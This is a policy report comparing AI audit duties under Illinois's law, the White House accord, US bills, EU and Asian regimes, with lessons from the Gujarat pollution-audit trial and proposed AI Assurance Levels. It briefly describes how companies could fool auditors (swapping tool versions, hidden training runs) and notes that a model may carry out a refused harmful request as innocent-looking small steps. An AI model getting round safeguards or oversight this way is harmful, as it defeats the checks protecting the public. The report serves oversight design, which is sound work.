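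A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The company must also provide a transparency report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

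The auditor's task is therefore mainly to check whether the company has done what Section 10 requires and what its own framework promises. The company sets the thresholds, so it could pass with undemanding ones if it publishes them and keeps to them. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, and a conscientious auditor could use this assessment to criticise a weak framework. But the Act gives the auditor no standard for how much catastrophic risk is too much.

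Incident reporting is largely outside the audit as well. Section 10 requires the framework to cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents, but the duty to report them to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15. An auditor following the wording closely could confirm that the company has a procedure for incidents without checking whether it reported each one on time.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may restrict how the auditor uses them, for example by forbidding copies, limiting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read them on the company's premises. These restrictions protect valuable secrets but could make the auditor's reasoning harder to recheck later.

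The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the assessment of internal controls
- the people who took part, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The report's entries on methods and information reviewed may be the most useful to a regulator in another country, because they show how much the auditor examined. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply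 with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

The audit clauses give the state no explicit right to the unredacted report. The agency and the Attorney General may request access, but the clause that lets them do so also allows redactions, so the state ordinarily sees much the same document as the public. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

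The Act also sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The company must retain an auditor every year, but the 30 days start only when it receives the report. If the audit is slow, the public might not see the first results until well into 2029.

### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois built its law on a template California and New York had already used. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both make large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's law also makes them disclose how far third-party evaluators helped assess a model, but a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026),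 Illinois requires independent verification instead of relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

Sources disagree on whether New York's law requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that it requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog" to the Illinois audit in either of the other states' laws, and DLA Piper calls Illinois the first state to require audits. The law firms are more likely to be right, and the news report may describe an earlier version of the bill.

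A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of such separate decisions as an emerging patchwork. The three states require similar frameworks from the same companies, so the patchwork is less of a problem for audits than it sounds. California officials can learn a good deal about the framework they regulate from the redacted Illinois report on a company's website.

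### Washington's order, accord and bills

The US federal government has no general audit duty for AI developers. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that shifted policy towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least for national security, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so a lasting duty on private companies to hire auditors would normally need an act of Congress.

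The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the source of the auditor deadline of 31 December, is a voluntary agreement that the six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
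2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

Under the accord, unlike in Illinois, the external auditor assesses whether the controls work, which could reveal a failure even in a company that has fully followed its framework. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, whereas in Illinois the public can read at least a redacted report. A regulator abroad might prefer to combine the accord's test of controls with Illinois's public reporting.

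The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows that governments may one day turn its measures into law. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself.

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal on audits came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would require large frontier developers to retain an "independent verification organization". The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license and oversee these auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audits would take place twice a year, and the auditors would have some protection from liability,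 according to IAPP. The center would routinely analyse the auditors' reports.

The auditor would also have a larger task than in Illinois, both checking compliance and judging whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The draft defines adequate as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

This fills the gap that Illinois left, but it may be very hard to apply consistently. Suppose two auditors agree that a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and passes the company. The other puts it at 1 in 20, for an expected loss of $50 billion, and fails it. Nobody can reliably tell which estimate is right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party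 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement even about what the main risks are and how they might arise.

Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 1 October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator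 Mark Warner.

Dozens of other AI bills are before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but few AI proposals become law. The House and Senate drafts each have a section on replacing state laws on AI model development. If Congress passed something similar before 2028, the Illinois audit might never take place in its present form.

### China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

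China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment before they reach the public. Providers must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities and explain their training data to inspectors who ask. A February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lets providers carry out the assessment themselves or hire a third party. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, builds on that document.

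Unlike the international frameworks, the TC260 document sets numerical pass marks. The assessor puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. These thresholds should make results from two Chinese assessors easy to compare. An American assessor could apply the same thresholds and still reach a different verdict, because the Chinese list of unacceptable content includes material that undermines state power or the socialist system.

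China's privacy law also imposes an audit duty in the strict sense. Since May 2025, any organisation that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people has had to audit its compliance at least every two years. It may use its own staff, though the authorities can order an outside audit after a serious incident. The duty applies to many AI companies, but it covers their handling of personal data, not the dangers of their models.

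South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. A decree defines these models by a threshold of 10^26 operations and other conditions. The Act also covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that make significant decisions about hiring or loans. Companies that offer it must have a risk management plan, human oversight and records of what they did. The Act requires them only to make an effort to assess effects on people's rights and to seek outside certification.

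Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, does not require audits or conformity assessments. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance. Separate voluntary guidelines for business contain detailed advice on testing and governance.

Singapore also relies on voluntary measures for AI in general. Its best-known tool is AI Verify, a testing framework that the government launched in 2022. It combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of qualities such as fairness and robustness. A company can run the tests itself and decide who sees the report. AI Verify does not set ethical standards, so a completed report does not mean that the system passed.

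Since a 2023 white paper, the United Kingdom has relied on its existing regulators to oversee AI. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can order an audit of how an organisation handles personal data, but it has also audited organisations with their consent. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, in which it made nearly 300 recommendations. An outsider may therefore have examined a British vendor's hiring tool more closely than an EU vendor's, although no British law requires an audit of every such tool.

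### The duties compared

| Law or commitment | Covers | Subject of the check | Assessor | Readers of the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring and most other Annex III uses | Providers | Quality system and the AI system's compliance | Internal | Authorities on request; public sees a database entry | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: biometrics | Providers | The same | Notified body, or internal if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | Notified body if used; authorities on request | 2 December 2027 |
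| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | Providers | The same, with the product's safety | Set by the product law, usually a notified body | Notified body; authorities on request | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Model risks and safeguards | Internal; also external evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
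| Illinois | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with Section 10 | External, every year | Public and state see a redacted report | 1 January 2028 |
| California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk | Internal | Public sees the company's own account | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Internal | Public sees the company's own account | 1 January 2027 |
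| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Whether controls work | Internal team and external auditor | Board committee | Hire auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| China: generative AI | Public services that could sway opinion | Training data and answers | Internal or external | Authorities | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea | Very large models; high-impact AI | Risk management | Internal | Ministry, for very large models | 22 January 2026 |
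| Japan | No audit duty | None | None | None | None |
| Singapore: AI Verify (voluntary) | Companies that choose it | Processes and technical tests | Usually the company | Whoever the company chooses | 2022 |
| United Kingdom: data protection | Organisations the regulator selects | Handling of personal data | Regulator | Regulator and organisation; sometimes a public summary | Existing power |

### Which duties one audit could satisfy

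If an American frontier developer wanted to hire one firm in 2028 and reuse its work everywhere, the requirements of Illinois and the accord would be the most compatible. The firm would have to audit compliance with Section 10 and test whether the controls work, but much of the same evidence would serve for both. The board could receive the full report and the public a redacted one.

California and New York would require no audit, but the same evidence could help the company show that its published statements are true. Some checks would need separate answers. California generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, so a report on the tenth day would meet only California's deadline. Definitions of an incident also differ. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would count under the House draft but not under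 that part of the Illinois definition.

The EU's Code of Practice would be harder to fit in. The same firm might qualify as an independent evaluator, but it would have to test each model around the time of release, so an annual audit that ended in March would be little use for a model released in September. The developer would still have to write its own report for the AI Office. In South Korea, the firm's findings could support the results that the developer submits to the ministry, but not replace them. China's assessment would need its own questions and answers in Chinese, judged against Chinese content rules.

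A company can usually use an outside auditor's work as evidence in a self-assessment, but it cannot use a self-assessment to meet a legal duty to hire an outside auditor. The hiring tool's vendor could include the selection rates from a New York City bias audit in its EU technical documentation, if it also had suitable data on European applicants. It could not substitute its EU declaration of conformity for the independent audit that New York City requires.

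Legal recognition is a separate obstacle, because one jurisdiction may not accept an audit done for another even when the work is identical. Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. Among other conditions, that law or document must require independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. The section does not mention foreign laws, so a developer whose European audit covered every point in Section 10 would still need an auditor and a report that met the Illinois requirements.

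## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

A company that needs an AI audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law and the White House accord leave the choice to the developer, and under the EU's AI Act most providers that need a notified body may pick any qualified one. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because an unhappy client can hire someone else next time.

When developers pay their auditors, the fees can distort the results even without bribery. Suppose an audit firm's only clients are four AI developers who pay equal fees. The firm could lose a quarter of its income by failing one of them, but it loses nothing by passing a developer that should have failed unless somebody finds out. A reputation for rigour is also worth money, but only if customers and regulators can tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one. Developers also have reasons to prefer leniency.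 Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such audits, warns that a report may show regulators where a developer is weak and later become evidence in court.

Regulators in other fields have tried or proposed six main remedies:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Companies shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right skills, or take money on the side |
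| A common pool pays a fixed fee | Pay depends on the findings | A company that still picks its auditor can still shop |
| Rotation after some years | Auditor and client grow too close | The next auditor has the same reason to please |
| Cooling-off period | Staff move straight between auditor and client | Fewer experts are available |
| Ban on consulting | Auditors check their own advice or protect other fees | The audit fee itself still matters |
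| Repeat checks by someone else | Nobody notices a false report | The second checker needs something definite to check |

Financial auditing relies mainly on the last four. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The lead partner must step down from the audit after five years, and an audit team member must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of also making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The researchers tested a reform intended to fundamentally change the incentives of third-party auditors,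 because they knew of none anywhere that had done so.

### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. The rules already included safeguards. An audit firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, each team had to be recertified every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

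The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half the plants in a new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

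1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

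To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that had stayed in it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

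Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random and paid from the pool, so the difference can't have come only from better auditors choosing to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants in the old system also raise the 0.21 estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

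This pattern fits how the board punished offenders. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The worst polluters therefore had reason to fear honest reports. If the board had never punished anyone, the same reports might have had no effect on pollution.

The trial tested the remedies together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but everyone in the new system was offered it at the same time. The researchers argue that each remedy depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford the measurements.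 Auditors had falsified readings widely under the old three-year limit, so that limit provides little evidence for rotation.

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the trial, reports that academic auditors recheck the work, but it does not list the accuracy bonus among the adopted measures. 3ie credits the reform to an unusual degree of agreement, even among the industries and the auditors, that the old system was failing.

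### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest, but the remedies depend on the size of the market. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were available for 473 plants. The White House accord covers six companies, and few audit firms have the skills to audit them.

Cooling-off and rotation rules are each sensible, but together they can exhaust a small supply of auditors. Suppose that four firms are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Two have sold it advice in the past two years, so a cooling-off rule excludes them. A third has audited it for three years and must rotate off. The regulator can then assign only the fourth, which can charge whatever it wants unless someone has fixed the fee.

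Payment from a common pool is easier to copy. Each developer would pay a levy, and a public body would pay the auditors at rates set in advance. According to Cooley, large developers in Illinois must already help pay to administer the state's law, so the state could collect audit fees the same way. The rates would need to vary more than in Gujarat, because developers differ more than textile plants do. An auditor paid a flat fee for a complicated company would be tempted to skip the difficult parts.

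Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology. No instrument measures whether a model's safeguards against misuse are adequate, so two competent teams may honestly disagree. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second team could then reward them for guessing what most auditors would say.

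A second team can still check parts of an AI audit in this way. It can confirm how much computing power a company used in training, whether the company ran a test on the stated date, and whether the logs contain the failures that the report mentions. For the judgements, the second team could review the first auditor's evidence and reasoning instead of making its own. The first auditor would have to keep good records, which a developer in Illinois can make difficult by restricting notes and copies.

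Hiring tools suit the Gujarat model much better. There are many vendors and employers, more firms could learn to do the audits, and a second auditor can recalculate selection rates from the same records. A government that wanted to try random assignment for AI could start with hiring tools, using enough audits to learn whether it works.

### Certifiers and the bodies above them

Someone also has to check that the auditors are competent. For certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, a certifier audits the company and an accreditation body assesses the certifier. The accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, covers the accreditation body itself.

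ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows certifiers to take fees from the clients they audit, though it acknowledges that this threatens their impartiality. The certifier has to identify such threats and show how it manages them. It may not sell advice on setting up management systems, and people who have advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. Whoever decides to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit. Under these rules, the company still chooses and pays the certifier, as the plants did in Gujarat before the trial.

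ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements these rules for certifiers of AI management systems, according to ISO (2025). It has its own clause on conflicts of interest, but its larger additions concern competence and audit time.

Under the general standard, each certifier must work out what its auditors need to know in each field and show that they know it. That is risky in a field where few certifiers have experience. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) says the new standard includes specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. BSI sells both the standard and certification, so it gains if companies trust the certificates. The ISO contents list shows separate requirements for general and specific technical competence, for evidence of auditors' knowledge and experience, and for outside auditors and technical experts. A certifier may therefore bring in a machine-learning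 specialist for part of an audit, which helps while specialists are scarce.

Audit time matters because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to cut the price is to send fewer people for fewer days. Under the usual rules for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, a company with 100 staff needs about seven auditor-days for its first certificate, and one with 1,000 staff needs about 13. Staff numbers are a poor guide to how much work an AI audit needs, since a company of 100 might run one simple scheduling tool or a model that millions of people use. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked examples. A required minimum audit time would have helped in Gujarat, where the market price did not cover the cost of the measurements, although it would not ensure that auditors used the time well.

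The accreditation body is supposed to catch certifiers that ignore these rules. It examines their procedures and records, watches some of their auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. ISO says ISO/IEC 42006 can serve as the criteria for this assessment. But the certifier pays the accreditation body, which creates the same conflict of interest that certifiers have with their own clients. The EU limits this conflict by allowing only one national accreditation body per member state and forbidding those bodies to compete or make a profit. In the United States, a certifier can choose among several accreditation bodies.

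Certifiers can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. A regulator that receives a certificate from abroad should therefore check who, if anyone, accredited the certifier, and whether the accreditation covers AI management systems. A certifier may be accredited only for information security, for example.

### The breast implants that passed

Even a competent certifier can check the wrong thing. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in many countries with the EU's CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone that did not meet the standards. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants.

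In its 2017 ruling on the case, the Court of Justice of the EU recorded that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV Rheinland had never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder admitted that staff had hidden the industrial silicone from the auditors. The woman who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

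The court held that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but they had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since tightened its medical device law, which now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

An AI company could deceive an auditor more easily than PIP, which had to hide barrels of silicone. A software vendor can show the auditor one version of a hiring tool and deliver another to customers. An auditor of the vendor's management system would still find version control, training records and a fairness policy in order. To detect this, the auditor would have to obtain the tool from a customer without warning and compare it with the version the vendor tested. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that anyone has made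 this check.

### A profession that Illinois needs by 2028

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires no accreditation and names no body to approve auditors in advance. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An audit firm could therefore hire its experts for a single audit, and the developer is the first to judge whether those experts are good enough.

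Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a separate consulting contract does. The developer must retain an auditor every year, so each year it can replace one it found too strict.

The act has no rotation or cooling-off rule either. A safety researcher could leave a developer in December and help audit it in January. The report would have to disclose any conflict of interest, but the act would not forbid the arrangement.

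The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reports a Chicago Tribune column's complaint that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

The complaint is fair for now. The necessary skills exist, but in different groups of people. As Desai points out, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. Mixed teams are the obvious answer, and the Illinois wording allows them. She also describes an early attempt to combine the two kinds of work. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, which offers a certification for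 AI agents, have paired an established examination of company controls with quarterly technical tests.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring work to her own firm and could shut out non-profit laboratories that have never sought accreditation. Independent quality review would still be worth having, because it would also expose poor work by firms like hers.

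Illinois could have enough auditors by 2028 and still have poor audits. Its new law will probably attract auditors, since large developers must pay someone to do the work. But Gujarat also had plenty of auditors after its court ordered audits in 1996, and many of them sold false readings for less than it would have cost to take real ones.

A strict cooling-off rule would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. It might be enough to bar former employees from auditing their old employer for two years while letting them audit its competitors. An expert who left one of the accord's six companies could then still audit the other five. The auditor would need to guard against old rivalries and leaks of trade secrets, but these problems are easier to handle than having no expert.

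### Even established auditors need inspectors

Inspectors find serious faults even in the work of financial auditors, who have the licences, standards and long experience that AI auditors lack. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

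In the latest results, published in August 2026, inspectors found deficiencies in 8% of the four largest firms' audits in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The rates were much higher at the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates do not show how common deficiencies are in audits generally.

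The improvement could mean that the auditors got better or that the inspectors became more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) doubts that such explanations are enough. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the article puts the odds of so large a drop happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. Over the same period, the securities regulator cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. The article suggests that the board may have removed findings that its inspectors had proposed, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

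Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law keeps the draft findings secret. It also bars the PCAOB from publishing its criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. Legislators who create an inspectorate for AI auditors could avoid this problem by requiring it to publish how it selects audits, how many proposed findings it drops, and why it drops them.

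Deficiency rates also vary with the kind of audit. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025. In 2024, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 39% of the listed-company audits it inspected across all firms, almost twice the rate for the big four.

Comparisons between countries are harder still. A 2025 survey of audit regulators from 52 jurisdictions found that the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one fault had risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The big four's American results improved, but this doesn't show that American auditors are better, because those results cover only four firms, and regulators elsewhere may choose riskier audits or count smaller faults.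 If countries ever publish deficiency rates for their AI auditors, one country could have a lower rate than another because its inspectors are weaker.

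## Setting the depth of an audit and carrying it out

A competent auditor with no conflict of interest can still report only on what the company let them examine. One auditor might test a model for three weeks through the interface that customers use, while another spends a year inside the company, and both might report no serious problems. A regulator in another country needs to know how thorough each audit was. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

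These grades of confidence apply to bad findings as well as good ones. An auditor working at a high audit level could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so it would be a mistake for a buyer to rank companies by the level of their audits.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | Example of a claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system; some internal information about it | The auditor's own tests, company documents, a few interviews | In three weeks, the auditor found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
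| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; logs, safety documents, decision records; staff in several departments | Repeats of the company's tests, extensive attacks on the system, comparison of policy with practice | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
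| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, for several independent teams | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat |

AAL-1 roughly matches the best work evaluators were already doing when the proposal appeared in January 2026. The auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs, including the model's written reasoning, and can switch some safety filters on and off. For most other information, such as how the company trained the model, the auditor relies on signed statements. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its documents. The auditor would probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company deliberately hid. Some other industries would not call such limited work an audit,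 but Brundage and colleagues include it because it is better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

At AAL-2, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they have checked themselves. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They can catch sloppy safety work and a company that reports only its most flattering test results. But they examine samples and assume that these are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

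AAL-3 removes most of these limits. Auditors may examine anything, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Auditors also use compute accounting, tracking how a company uses its computing power so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap in the accounts. The remaining danger is that a company could tamper with the monitoring equipment, so a government that expected a developer to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

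AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day help to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several unconnected teams would check the same facts, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. These auditors could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

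### Which level to require

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The proposal leaves open who should have to meet the two highest levels.

One objection is cost. Their loose estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They reply that lower levels are enough where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and that automation could lower prices, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for tests. The objection is weak for the companies that Illinois will regulate, because a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend only about 0.2% of it on a $1 million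 audit. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 3% to 6% of it on AAL-1 alone, but that is a better reason to exempt small developers than to weaken the audit for large ones.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because an auditor who can read a company's training methods can also leak them, and several competitors may share the same auditor. The proposed solution is borrowed from company mergers, where a separate team studies a rival's secrets in a sealed room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested software that protects both sides' secrets by letting evaluators run tests in a sealed computing environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

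The last objection is that nobody can yet do most of this, and Brundage and colleagues largely agree. In January they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They guessed that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for research and trials now, so that the methods exist when they are needed. That is sensible, but a law that demanded AAL-3 today would produce either no audits or audits wrongly labelled AAL-3.

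### From the scope to the interviews

At every level, the auditor and the company first **agree on the scope and criteria** in writing. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to release none that exceeds a stated danger threshold. It released five models this year, and an auditor has to find out whether it kept the promise.

The audit should cover models that only the company's staff use, as well as the best-known product. The same model can become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so the auditor needs to record the configuration as well as the version. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still carry it out as a series of small steps that each look innocent. Strong security around the product does little to protect the model if thieves can copy it from a poorly defended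 research server.

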